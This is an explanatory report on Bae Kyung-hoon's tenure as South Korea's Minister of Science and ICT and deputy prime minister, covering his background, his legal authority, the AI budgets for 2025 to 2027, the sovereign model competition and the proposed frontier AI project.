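# Bae Kyung-hoon as South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT and the 2025 AI policy turn

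## Who is Bae Kyung-hoon and why was he made science minister?

Bae Kyung-hoon is a South Korean computer-vision researcher and former LG executive. He became Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) in July 2025 and was also made a deputy prime minister that October. His ministry is responsible for science, public research funding, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. He still held both posts on 2 December 2026 (Park, 2026).

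Lee Jae-myung, the president who chose Bae, took office in June 2025 after Yoon Suk-yeol, the conservative who had declared martial law the previous December, was impeached and removed. Lee wanted South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. According to Ahn's *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* (2025), Lee planned to raise more than 100 trillion won (about $72 billion) of public and private money for the industry. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (2026), in a survey of Lee's science policy, sees a change of direction from Yoon's government in AI, basic research and the training of researchers. That view needs some qualification for AI, because much of what Lee announced resembled earlier policies under Yoon.

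### AI policy before July 2025

The top-three goal dates from Yoon's government, which launched a council of officials and companies to pursue it in April 2024, according to smartcity.go.kr's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* (2024). On 26 September that year, Yoon chaired the first meeting of a National AI Committee, meant as the central body for AI policy. Its members included thirty people from the private sector and ten officials of ministerial rank, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). KoreaWho's *Bae Kyung-hoon* (2026) lists Bae as one of the private members, so he had a role in AI policy under Yoon before becoming minister in the next government.

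The committee set a target of reaching the top three by 2027. It also decided on a national AI computing centre costing 2 trillion won. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, the centre would have a capacity of more than two exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). That was fifteen times what the country then had, and about the output of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which companies train large AI models. Private investors would put money into a joint company, the state-owned Korea Development Bank would finance the rest, and the centre would be ready by 2030. Companies pledged a further 65 trillion won of AI investment over four years. Yoo (2024), in *South Korea declares 'all-out' effort to be a world AI leader*, wrote that the programme gave priority to promoting industry, though the government also promised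 a safety institute and an AI law. The state's own AI budget was smaller than these sums, at 1.4 trillion won in 2024 and 1.8 trillion in 2025 (The Korea Times, 2024).

The plans continued after Yoon's impeachment and became more specific under Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister, who was acting president in early 2025. The science ministry's work plan for the year, summarised by the law firm Shin & Kim (2025), listed the top-three goal first among its tasks and included a 1 trillion won project to develop general-purpose AI. In February Choi promised 10,000 high-performance GPUs by the end of the year and 8,000 more in the first half of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Expand AI Computing with 18,000 GPUs*. The Assam Tribune's *South Korea to secure 10,000 GPUs this year* reported that the country had about 2,000 at the end of 2023.

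Three days later Choi announced a project called "World Best LLM". An LLM, or large language model, is a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just shaken the industry with its models, and Choi wanted South Korea to have a competitive one. Jie (2025) reported that the government would pick a national team and supply it with GPUs and research money. The sovereign model project, the state competition to build Korean AI models that began after Bae took office five months later, recognisably follows this design.

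Yoon left his successor a cut in research funding to reverse. In 2023 he had attacked what he called an "R&D cartel" of vested interests in research. The science ministry then withdrew its draft budget and told state institutes to plan for less, and they offered cuts of around 20 percent, according to The Korea Times (2023). The National Assembly slightly reduced the government's proposed cuts, but the 2024 research budget still fell 15 percent, to 26.5 trillion won, which The Star's *South Korea approves historic cut to R&D budget* (2023) described as the first cut in 33 years. Yoon's government raised the figure to 29.6 trillion won for 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's R&D Budget 29.7 Trillion Won* reported two opposition lawmakers' calculation that this was still 4.2 percent below 2023 after inflation. Lee therefore inherited an ambitious AI programme, most of it still to be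 built, and a research community aggrieved by the cuts.

### Samsung Thales, SK Telecom and LG

Bae was born in Seoul in 1976 and took his degrees at Kwangwoon University there, finishing with a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. In 2006 he joined Samsung Thales, a defence-electronics venture between a Samsung company and the French firm Thales, and in 2011 he moved to the mobile operator SK Telecom. These dates come from the ministry's CV, reproduced by the Austrian science ministry (BMBWF, 2026). KoreaWho lists his work as AI for unmanned systems at Samsung Thales and image recognition and big data at SK Telecom.

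He joined LG in 2016, first as a research fellow at the group's economic research institute. From 2018 he directed AI technology at LG Uplus, its telecommunications company, and from 2019 he was vice president for AI at LG Science Park. He then became the founding head of LG AI Research, the group's central AI laboratory. Ahn dates this to 2020, while the ministry's curriculum vitae gives 2021.

The laboratory's main product is EXAONE, a family of large language models. Ahn dates the first very large model to 2021, a commercial version to 2023, the open-source release of the third generation to 2024, and EXAONE Deep to March 2025. Ahn calls EXAONE Deep the first Korean reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Bae ran the laboratory, and most accounts credit him with leading or overseeing the work. He received a state decoration, the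 Silver Tower Order of Industrial Service Merit, for bringing large-scale AI to market. That accomplishment is arguably more relevant than designing a model for a minister who would soon be choosing which companies' models to support.

By then he was also a regular adviser to government. He joined the board of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency as a non-executive director in 2023 and the National AI Committee in 2024. In 2025 he chaired the AI policy committee of the software industry's trade association. Ahn reports that early that year he told a National Assembly hearing that going without a sovereign foundation model would be like "forfeiting national strategic assets". A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In this debate, it is "sovereign" if a country builds it with its own infrastructure, data and expertise. Some months before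 he was offered the ministry, Bae had thus argued in public for what became the new government's best-known AI project.

### Nomination, hearing and first promises

Lee nominated him on 23 June 2025. One later newspaper report gives the date as 22 June, but the presidential office issued its statement, summarised in MLex's *South Korea nominates AI, tech experts to head ICT, SMEs ministries* (2025), on the 23rd. Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, directly linked the choice to the top-three goal.

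The confirmation hearing on 14 July began with a dispute over the committee's chair, Choi Min-hee. Members of the conservative People Power Party had fixed placards to their laptops denouncing her "dictatorship". The questions about Bae himself concerned his military service and his departure from LG, according to Financial News' *Candidate for Minister Baek Kyung-hoon* (2025). Bae had completed an MBA and a Stanford programme while doing research work in place of ordinary service. He answered that the course was online, took him four months, and had not interfered with his duties. Critics also objected that he had stayed on as head of LG's laboratory after his nomination. Bae said he had asked to resign and that the company had processed his retirement as of 30 June. The date had some importance because LG was soon competing for state support in the sovereign model project.

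None of this delayed his appointment. Both parties on the committee agreed to adopt the hearing report on 15 July, and Lee approved the appointment the same day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Approves Appointment of Bae Kyunghoon as Science Minister* (2025). The presidential office announced it on the 16th, making Bae the first of Lee's nineteen ministerial nominees to be appointed. He took office on 17 July and gave his inaugural speech that day at the government complex in Sejong.

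His boldest promise at the hearing was that sovereign AI "should be made by this year or next year", meaning by the end of 2026. He did not say how to judge whether that had been achieved. He also wanted GPUs and the national computing centre quickly, and Korean-designed AI chips to reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia. Asked about the AI Basic Act, the general AI law due to take effect in January 2026, he favoured delaying fines.

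Three days later, he raised the standard, telling reporters after the inauguration that the model had to be world-class, not just usable in Korea. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyun, New Science and ICT Minister*, he expected large companies, startups and universities to form consortia and share the results as open source. The government would buy high-quality data from experts where companies had trouble obtaining it, because ordinary public and private data fell well short of what training required.

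Bae's inaugural speech covered AI, research and talent. On AI, he kept Yoon's computing centre and top-three goal, added a national platform for training data, and pledged that every citizen would have access to AI. He departed further from the previous government on research. He promised stable and predictable support for basic research, which the 2024 cuts had hurt, and said he would finish abolishing the preliminary feasibility studies that research projects had to pass, as Financial News' *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated* (2025) reported. He also offered AI-centred universities and better treatment of researchers, though he told his staff that a place where research could continue mattered more than a high salary.

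At a press conference for his fiftieth day in office, Bae later defined "top three" as reaching a level comparable to the United States and China by 2030, according to BizHankook's *Minister of Science and ICT Bae Kyung-hoon*. Yoon's target year had been 2027, so Bae's deadline was more lenient, but his definition was far more demanding than third place in a ranking. In the 2024 index by Tortoise Media, a British news company, South Korea came sixth with 27.3 points, against 100 for the United States and 53.9 for China, so a country could climb to third and still be far behind China.

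### The argument over appointing an executive

Bae was one of several technology executives whom Lee brought into government that month. On 15 June Lee had appointed Ha Jung-woo, head of the AI Innovation Center at Naver, the country's largest internet company, as his first senior secretary for AI and future planning. Lee nominated Han Seong-sook, Naver's chief executive from 2017 to 2022, as minister of small businesses and startups on the same day as Bae. The National Assembly approved her as prime minister on 30 June 2026 (People's Daily Online, *S. Korean National Assembly approves Han Seong-sook as new PM*, 2026). Ha and Bae both wanted South Korea to build its own models, so the president's office and the ministry started out in agreement on the main question of AI policy.

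The presidential office gave an economic reason for hiring from companies. An official called it "an extraordinary measure" to break down barriers between the public and private sectors, and spoke of fears that the country might have no new source of growth for the next five or ten years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Born in 1976 and Head of LG AI Research Institute*. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI laboratory, told Ahn that AI was changing from week to week and that decisions had to be fast and precise. He said Bae was one of only a handful of Koreans who could develop a frontier model (one near the best in the world) from start to finish. Choi thought a generalist or a career official would be too slow.

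The software industry was delighted with Bae's appointment. Cho Joon-hee, president of its trade association, said that policy might finally come from people who had built language models, since most other experts were professors. Cho was not a neutral judge, because Bae had been chairing the association's AI policy committee. The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyung Hoon*, which reported Cho's comments, also reported some surprise inside the ministry, where an official said ministers had usually come from universities or administration. Bae's predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, was a materials scientist at Seoul National University, and Yoo's predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, was a semiconductor engineer there.

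Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of that university, described scientists' doubts about Bae in a newspaper column a week after the inauguration, *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention* (Oh, 2025). Some wondered whether a man from the private sector would grasp the complexities of government and public institutions, and others feared for the sciences outside AI. Oh was inclined to give Bae the benefit of the doubt. He argued that South Korea got fewer breakthroughs than it should from its heavy spending on public research, partly because officials who feared audits funded only safe projects, and that someone with corporate experience might be better able to change that.

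The reply is reasonable, but it relies more on hope about Bae's management than on his record in public office. His advisory posts had taught him how AI policy was made, but he had not run a department. The professors before him had not necessarily run one either, but they had spent their careers in the system of universities and grants that the ministry pays for. At a meeting with ministry staff on his first day, Bae said he did not want to draw a line between the private and public sectors. Oh expected the difference to matter for the budget, because Bae would have to win over the finance ministry, which had a say in it, before he could restore the research programmes as he had just promised.

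## What authority did the deputy prime minister's post give him?

The post of deputy prime minister gave Bae a senior place in the cabinet and a legal mandate to coordinate other ministries on science and AI. He could not give those ministries orders, and other officials kept control of the budget.

A deputy prime minister in South Korea is a minister who holds the extra rank while running a department. The president leads the government, the prime minister supervises the ministries, and two deputies each coordinate a broad field of policy. The finance minister is the deputy for the economy. Until October 2025 the other deputy was responsible for social affairs, and no science minister had held the rank for 17 years.

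### The earlier science deputy premiership

President Roh Moo-hyun raised the science minister to deputy prime minister in 2004. His successor, Lee Myung-bak, merged the ministry with education in 2008 and abolished the post, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology Reinstated After 17 Years* (2025). Some veterans remember it as a powerful office. Jung Yoon, a former vice minister of science, said in The Asia Business Daily's *Let Us Reinstate the Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology* that attendance was higher at the science ministers' meetings than at cabinet meetings.

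The ministry also gained an innovation office that divided research money among departments. But the finance ministry first set a spending ceiling for each department, and a finance ministry official often headed the office. The Asia Business Daily's *Elevation Alone Is Not Enough* attributes the post's decline partly to these limits, and warned in 2025 that reviving the post without budget powers might change only its title.

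Reviving the post had support across the parties before Lee Jae-myung won the presidency and did it. Choi Min-hee, the Democrat who later chaired Bae's confirmation hearing, had led a bill for it. Kim Moon-soo, the conservative candidate and Lee Jae-myung's main opponent, also promised it. A third candidate, Lee Jun-seok, wanted to merge the science and education ministries and have three deputy prime ministers.

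### What the law says

The interior ministry published the reorganisation plan on 7 September 2025, which would abolish the deputy premiership for social affairs and give the rank to Bae. The cabinet approved the amended Government Organization Act on 30 September, and the new system took effect on 1 October. The next day the then prime minister, Kim Min-seok, held the first of a series of meetings with his two deputies as permanent members.

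The Act is printed in the Ministry of Government Legislation's *2026 Handbook of Legislative Affairs* (2026). Under Article 19, the science minister "oversees and coordinates" the relevant ministries on science, technology and AI policy, under the prime minister's orders. The finance minister has the same power over economic policy. The Act uses "direct and supervise" for the president and the prime minister, and the weaker "oversee and coordinate" for the deputies. MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025) therefore overstates the power when it describes Bae's ministry as gaining authority to "direct" other government bodies.

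Only the president, or the prime minister with the president's approval, can suspend or cancel a minister's order. If another minister rejects Bae's view, Bae has to persuade that minister or take the matter to the prime minister or president. Any minister could already ask the prime minister to coordinate related work elsewhere in government. The deputy prime minister's post gave Bae a standing mandate to do this coordinating himself.

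He also moved up the order of succession and would take over if neither the prime minister nor the finance minister could serve. The amendment also added "AI policy" to the science ministry's duties, which gave it a firmer claim to the subject against other departments.

### New offices and a ministers' meeting

Inside the ministry, an AI bureau became a larger AI Policy Office with two divisions. One plans policy, drafts the legal framework, including rules on safety and trust, and is responsible for training AI specialists. The other handles computing power, data and cloud services, and helps public bodies, industry and the regions adopt AI. A new director general for policy cooperation reports directly to Bae, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister System for Science, Technology, and Artificial Intelligence Officially Launched*. On 30 September the ministry launched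 six task forces with about forty outside experts, on subjects from public services to AI infrastructure, according to Shin & Kim's notice on the AI core project task forces (2025). These changes gave Bae more staff and expertise for dealing with other ministries, but none of these offices can issue instructions to those ministries.

Bae deals with other ministers mainly through the regular meeting on science, technology and AI that he chairs. An earlier version began in 2018, but Yoon's government discontinued it. About 20 ministers and senior officials attended the first of the new meetings on 24 November 2025, according to MLex's *South Korean ministers hold inaugural AI meeting* (2025). Bae chaired the thirteenth on 30 September 2026, so the meetings have taken place more than once a month on average. One in April 2026 dealt with turning research into products and training AI security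 specialists, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Making the 35 Trillion Won R&D Budget Tangible*. At the eighth meeting, Bae said he would review each ministry's progress in adopting AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paik Kang-hoon Presides Over the 8th Science and Technology*.

These meetings can settle a common position but cannot make binding rules on their own. In November 2025 Bae's ministers' meeting announced a plan that included loosening restrictions on how researchers spend their grants. Making this change binding required a decree, which the cabinet passed on 28 April 2026. According to Shin & Kim, researchers may now spend up to 10 percent of most direct project costs, to a maximum of 50 million won, on everyday needs such as materials, travel and meetings without sorting them into categories. Some projects could use the rule from June, and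 the rest must wait until 2027.

### The argument over his title

Ministry officials generally wanted "AI" in the new title because AI was largely the reason the post had been restored, a senior official told The Asia Business Daily (2025) on 1 October 2025. They preferred "Deputy Prime Minister for Science, Technology and AI" and planned to consult the presidential office and the interior ministry about it.

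The president's appointment letter already used the formal title, "Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Science and ICT", which leaves out AI. Korean reporters were still using that title a year later, as in Lee Gil-dong's photo report on the 13th science and technology ministers' meeting (2026). The meeting's usual Korean name also leaves out AI, although the ministry had included it when announcing the forum. The CIA's *Leaders and Cabinet Members* (2026) lists Bae as deputy prime minister for science and technology. The wording matters little in practice, since the Act makes him responsible for coordinating AI policy whichever version is used.

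### Sharing AI policy with the president's office and the committee

Bae shares responsibility for AI with a senior secretary in the president's office and with the National AI Strategy Committee, the successor to Yoon's National AI Committee. The Korean news site Digital Today described the arrangement as a triangle. The secretary advises the president and sets the national agenda, the committee designs policy for the whole government, and the ministry manages budgets and carries out projects.

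President Lee chairs the committee. Two articles of the AI Basic Act provide for the committee and its functions (Ministry of Science and ICT, English text, 2026). A standing (full-time) vice chair runs it from day to day, and Bae is a non-standing vice chair. The committee's main product is the national AI action plan, which serves as the government's basic AI plan for 2026 to 2028. According to the plan's summary, the committee held about a hundred meetings in three months before it had a draft. The ministries' chief AI officers, who are vice ministers, discussed the draft in a council chaired by the president's AI secretary. The secretary can therefore reach every ministry without going through Bae.

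The committee can put pressure on a slow ministry in several ways. It checks progress every quarter and helps ministries plan new AI projects for the next year's budget, looking for duplicated spending. The government's annual evaluation of ministries also included AI indicators in 2026, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon to lead the National AI Strategy Committee too*. Like Bae's meetings, these methods depend on persuasion and the president's backing, and the president's chairmanship probably matters more than any of them.

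### The vacancies of 2026

Two of the three officials leading AI policy left their posts in the spring of 2026 to run in by-elections on 3 June. Ha Jung-woo, the senior secretary for AI, ran for a parliamentary seat in Busan and lost. Lim Moon-young, the committee's standing vice chair, resigned on 12 May to run in Gwangju.

The committee announced on 14 May that Bae would do Lim's job as well as his own, though he formally remained a non-standing vice chair. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026) reported that the official reasons were his expertise and the need for continuity. Nobody replaced Ha in the president's office for about four months, so the science ministry also took on much of the work of coordinating AI policy.

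Bae's influence was probably greatest in these months, but giving one person so much work was a problem. He was already responsible for research, telecommunications, cybersecurity and the postal service. In April he had appeared before a government task force on the cost of living to explain changes to mobile phone tariffs. An industry official told Digital Today that his burden had become "very heavy". His roles also overlapped awkwardly, since he now led both the committee that checked progress on the action plan and one of the main ministries carrying it out.

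President Lee filled the vacancies on 30 August. Ha returned as the committee's standing vice chair. Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee and a lawmaker from the small Rebuilding Korea Party, became senior secretary for AI. The president also created a post for large industrial projects and gave it to Lee Won-ju, an energy official (MLex, *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third*, 2026).

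These appointments came with a wider reshuffle that replaced six minister-level officials (Hwang, *The Blue House Also Undergoes a Shake-up*, 2026). Bae kept his ministry and his rank, but the other deputy prime minister, Koo Yun-cheol, lost both. Lee Hyoung-il, a career finance official, was nominated to succeed Koo, with the 2027 budget due the following week (The Citizen, *South Korea names veteran technocrat Lee Hyoung-il as new finance chief*, 2026). The reshuffle did not change Bae's legal powers, but it relieved him of the committee's daily business and gave him a new colleague to deal with on economic policy.

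### Was the ministry a "control tower"?

South Korean officials often call a body that leads policy across government a "control tower". The ministry used the phrase for itself when Bae became deputy prime minister, and he used it in May 2026 when he took charge of the committee. But by the end of August, two others had also claimed the role. Ha called the committee the "top control tower" of AI policy, as Ahn Se-jun (2026) reported in *National AI Strategy Committee Vice Chair Ha Jung-woo*. Lee Hae-min promised to act as a control tower from the president's office, according to Kim (2026) in *Lee Hae-min on nomination as Cheong Wa Dae AI chief*.

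This could be harmless if the three keep to their own work. Jang (2026), in *"The gap in the Lee government's AI line is over"*, reported that some in the industry hoped they would, because Lee Hae-min knew legislation and global platforms, Ha knew policy design and industry, and Bae had run the programmes. Jang also reported worries that several bodies might review the same project and slow decisions, especially if the committee got involved in the details.

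Ha gave some grounds for that worry on his first day. He said the government should review whether the sovereign model project, which Bae's ministry runs, still served its original purpose and could narrow the gap with the best models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). A strategy committee can reasonably ask this, but doing so gives it a say in the ministry's best-known AI programme. Ha also promised to settle disputes between ministries (Financial News, 2026, *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination on key issues*), which is close to the job the Act gives Bae.

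The action plan's first progress review is the best evidence that coordination was working. In May 2026 the committee found that 288 of the plan's 326 tasks (88 percent) were on schedule for the first quarter. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a task can be on schedule long before it achieves anything, and the committee had approved the plan only on 25 February, little more than a month before the quarter ended. The 31 lead ministries also assessed their own progress, although the committee's experts then reviewed the results.

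The other 38 tasks show the limits of Bae's position more clearly. The committee had to add detail to some, arrange cooperation on those that involved several ministries, and keep trying to secure funding for the following year. Supporters of a science deputy premiership had hoped mainly for better cooperation and easier access to funding.

The law gave Bae little power over the budget. The amended Act put budget-making in a separate Ministry of Planning and Budget under the prime minister. Bae comes ahead of its minister in the order of succession, but nothing in the Act lets him tell that minister what to fund. In 2025 Kwon Jae-cheol, who had advised the science deputy prime minister under Roh, proposed that plans agreed at the ministers' meeting go to the president for approval and then straight to the government's fiscal strategy meeting, before the finance ministry could reorder the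 priorities. Others suggested a reserve fund for research needs that arose during the year. The Act contains neither idea, and in 2026 Bae still had to persuade the budget authorities to pay for the frontier AI project, the state's much larger attempt to build a Korean model near the world's best.

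## Where has the AI money gone and what has it produced?

The ministry has spent more of its new AI money on GPUs than on anything else. The money helped several Korean teams build large models, but in September 2026 Bae acknowledged that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese models. By then he had put a second, much more expensive attempt, the frontier AI project, into the 2027 budget, and the National Assembly funded it in December.

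### The budgets for 2025, 2026 and 2027

The government's total AI budget is larger than the AI budget of Bae's ministry. In October 2025 Bae said the government total for 2026 was 10.1 trillion won, three times the year before, according to Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025). That implies a little over 3 trillion won for 2025. Yoon's government had planned 1.8 trillion, so either the state added money during the year or officials later counted more programmes as AI. For 2027 the ministry's AI budget is 9.4 trillion won, or 57 percent of the government total, according to Seo Hyo-bin's *Science ministry to put 9.4 trillion won into AI next year* (2026). The government total is therefore about 16.5 trillion won.

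In September 2026 the ministry proposed a 2027 budget of 29.65 trillion won, including 9.42 trillion for AI. *Science ministry raises next year's AI budget by 85%* (Jang Yu-mi, 2026) gives the 2026 figures as 23.82 trillion and 5.09 trillion. AI's share of the ministry's budget would therefore rise from about 21 to 32 percent. The ministry announced an 84.3 percent increase in AI spending, slightly below the 85 percent that Jang's figures give.

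| Trillion won | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, whole government | 10.1 | about 16.5 | +64% |
| AI, science ministry | 5.09 | 9.42 | +85% |
| Science ministry, everything except AI | 18.73 | 20.23 | +8% |
| Research, whole government | 35.5 | 39.4 | +11% |

*The research figure for 2027 is final. The other 2027 figures come from the September proposal.*

Of the ministry's 9.42 trillion won, 5.59 trillion is for leading models and technology and 1.86 trillion for AI services. Education, public access and international work get 1.17 trillion. The remaining 0.8 trillion pays for three "mega-projects" on data centres, chips and physical AI (robots and other machines).

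GPU spending rises from 2.08 trillion to 3.85 trillion won, taking 41 percent of the ministry's AI budget in both years. Jang nonetheless describes the 2027 budget as a move beyond infrastructure, and spending on training data rises from 30 billion to 800 billion won. Critics had already objected in 2026 that the GPU spending mostly benefited foreign chip makers and the few Korean companies able to run very large projects. The usual answer is that training a leading model requires the chips and Korean companies cannot afford enough of them, which justifies buying GPUs but not any particular way of distributing them.

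Some smaller budget items are growing quickly. Funding for research on AI safety technology nearly doubles to 15.2 billion won, which is still less than 0.2 percent of the ministry's AI budget. The number of AI-centred universities, which Bae promised in his inaugural speech, rises from 18 to 67, but their total funding rises only from 118 billion to 185 billion won, so the average university will get less than half as much as before.

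The ministry also speaks of 550 trillion won for AI data centres. Most of this is to come from companies such as SK, GS and Naver, with help from foreign investors, according to Park Jun-ho's *Science ministry stakes its hopes on a world-leading AI model* (2026). The figure therefore does not belong in a comparison of state budgets.

### Does AI crowd out other science?

The ministry's spending on everything except AI rises by 8 percent in 2027, although some scientists feared when Bae took office that AI would grow at the expense of their fields. The government's total research budget grows by 11 percent to 39.4 trillion won, after an even larger rise in 2026, according to Jung Jong-oh (2026) in *Next year's government R&D budget confirmed at 39.4 trillion won*.

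Much of the AI money comes from outside the research budget. Jung puts AI research across the government at 4 trillion won, so at least 5.4 trillion won of the ministry's AI spending must come from outside that budget. Basic research gets 3.6 trillion won.

A weaker version of the objection has more merit, because AI takes about three-quarters of the ministry's extra money for 2027. A boom in the chip industry has raised tax revenue, and total government spending grows by 13.3 percent. Research spending grows more slowly, so its share of the budget is slightly smaller than in 2026. Other sciences can grow alongside AI while revenue is rising this fast, but they would probably have to compete with it more directly for funding if the boom ended.

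Kim Kee-eung, an AI researcher and professor at KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, feared that the money would go to catching up with today's models rather than inventing new methods. He also asked the government to pay attention to students and young researchers, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *Government pours 9.4 trillion won into AI*.

### The sovereign model project

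The sovereign model project is a knockout competition. The ministry gives each team GPUs and data, evaluates the models every few months, and reduces the number of teams. Its target is a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's latest leading models.

In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the startup Upstage, and NC AI, which belongs to a games company.

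A dispute about what counted as a Korean model broke out just before the first evaluation. On 1 January 2026, the head of another AI company alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Upstage publicly presented its training records the next day, and the accuser later apologised. Naver Cloud came under scrutiny next and acknowledged that its model contained a vision encoder from the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder converts images into a form the rest of the model can use.

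The ministry let teams borrow a published design, but they had to start with untrained weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and do the training themselves. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing this requirement and NC AI for its lower overall score. It had planned to eliminate only one team, so it reopened a place, which the startup Motif Technologies won in February.

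The rule makes sense if the purpose is independence, since a team that has done its own training knows how to do it again. But complying with it is little evidence of a model's quality, and a company choosing an AI model for its factory may not care where the encoder came from.

For the second evaluation, in the summer of 2026, the ministry added tests by ordinary users. Motif was eliminated, leaving SK Telecom, Upstage and Bae's former employer, LG AI Research. In September the ministry rejected Motif's objection and said it would explain its reasons in detail later.

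The three remaining teams have until the end of January 2027 to finish their next models. Lee Na-yeon reported that the ministry expects to complete the third evaluation in mid-February, choose two teams and give them a fourth round of support. Each team had the equivalent of 500 to 735 Nvidia B200 GPUs in July 2026, and Bae put the figure at about 1,000 in October.

### How good are the Korean models?

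Bae's favourite evidence is Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which counted eight "notable" Korean models in 2025. Only the United States and China had more. The count is independent, but it covers the whole country and does not measure how close the models are to the best.

In a Facebook post on 30 September 2026, which Seo Hyo-bin reported, Bae wrote that South Korea had to take seriously that many workplaces were using Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He wanted the project's next goal to be a model that people chose to use, and not just a few more points on a benchmark.

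Bae told the National Assembly on 6 October that in the third round the teams were aiming to come close to the open models used around the world, which also suggests that their own models were still behind. Korean companies have trained their own large models, which meets much of his promise of sovereign AI by the end of 2026. But by his own account, they had not yet produced the world-class model he also wanted.

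The government is also trying to create users directly. "AI for All" combines a free chatbot for the whole population, running on Korean models, with AI agents for public services and other specialised tasks. In July the ministry promised to launch it before the end of 2026, and in late August it chose three consortia, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to provide it.

The 2027 budget includes 250 billion won for AI for All. An official told Seo that this would be enough to rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs and serve 10 million users a day. That is 25,000 won a year per daily user, which is cheap if people use the service. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, warned that the state could squeeze out private companies if it built public chatbots itself. He told Kim Dong-won that the government should be the first customer for Korean AI services. Hiring three consortia partly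 addresses his concern, though it mostly helps companies that are already large.

### Why Bae wanted a frontier model as well

Bae raised the government's GPU targets soon after becoming deputy prime minister. In October 2025 he said South Korea would reach 50,000 GPUs before the existing 2028 deadline and 200,000, including private purchases, by 2030. Yoon's government had planned to add 18,000 by mid-2026. The 2026 budget funded 15,000 more and work on the national computing centre, which had broken ground by September.

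In April 2026, the ministry began to doubt that this was enough, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible for AI, told Lee Na-yeon that officials consulted companies and experts until mid-June. They concluded that competition had moved to a different level and that South Korea could not keep up by dividing GPUs among several teams.

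Bae made the case on 20 July, at a press conference marking his first year in office. He said a model of that class would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs, costing about 3.5 trillion won. He was still trying to persuade the budget authorities, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026) in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. He expected governments to tighten their control of the best models, which he said were "almost like nuclear weapons." He thought the United States had already moved away from open models and that China might follow.

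The September budget proposal gave him slightly more than he had asked for. It included 3.85 trillion won for the 10,000 GPUs, 800 billion for high-quality data totaling about a trillion tokens (small units of text), and 25 billion for training specialists. The total is 4.675 trillion won, about $3.2 billion at July's exchange rate.

In the autumn Bae called frontier AI a "national strategic asset" and predicted a widening gap between countries that had it and those that did not. On 6 October he added a more speculative argument, reported by Park Jong-jin, that South Korea should prepare for the possibility of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and acquire the ability to lead its development.

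His vice minister, Ryu, had a more modest aim. In answers that Ahn Se-jun published in full, Ryu thought it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but believed that public and private money together could produce something close to the best Chinese models. This goal is more believable, and it also fits the strategic argument, because a model at that level would be far better than none if foreign governments cut off access. But it would not put South Korea on a level with the United States by 2030, as Bae's own definition of the top-three goal requires. The Chinese companies will also have improved their models by the time the Korean one is ready.

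### State equity and the October audit

The government plans to buy a stake in the developer instead of giving it a grant. Private investors would match that sum, and the Korea Development Bank would review the investment. The state could recover its money if the model sells, but it would also own part of a company in a market it supports and regulates.

The opposition attacked the sovereign model project at the National Assembly's annual audit of the ministries in October. Its main questioner, Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party, said on 6 October that the project had achieved very little compared with its publicity and that some people feared an "AI Daejang-dong" (Seo Hyo-bin and Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *Bae answers "AI Daejang-dong" concerns*). Daejang-dong is a property development that made enormous profits for a few private investors while President Lee was mayor of the city. Bae replied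 that the evaluations were producing results, that many startups were taking part, and that AI had advanced faster than anyone expected when the project began.

Park also asked who had decided to spend 4.6 trillion won and where the minutes were. Bae said he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the budget authorities. Some of the minutes had not been written because the work was still at the idea-gathering stage, according to Seo (2026), in *Bae says he proposed the frontier AI project himself*.

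The two men returned to the subject on 23 October. Park now described a 16 trillion won venture, with about 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He feared that it would give a favoured group a monopoly and that companies would feel pressure to contribute. He also asked for the draft budget that the ministry had sent to the budget authorities on 29 May. According to Seo (2026), *Bae says frontier AI was not a presidential order*, Bae replied that the president had not ordered the project and that the ministry had handed over all its official records. He said lawmakers could read the draft budget but not keep a copy, because the budget authorities objected.

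Bae said he had at first considered giving the frontier project to the two winners of the sovereign model project. But their support would have jumped from about 1,000 GPUs each to more than 10,000, and he expected complaints of favouritism. The ministry therefore decided to hold a separate open competition and provide funding through equity instead of a grant.

The open competition is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, because companies outside the sovereign model project can enter. But the money is still concentrated, since the project is meant to stop GPUs being spread thinly. Bae's answer about the records was weaker, because by his own account the ministry was still collecting ideas in October for a project it had put in the budget a month earlier.

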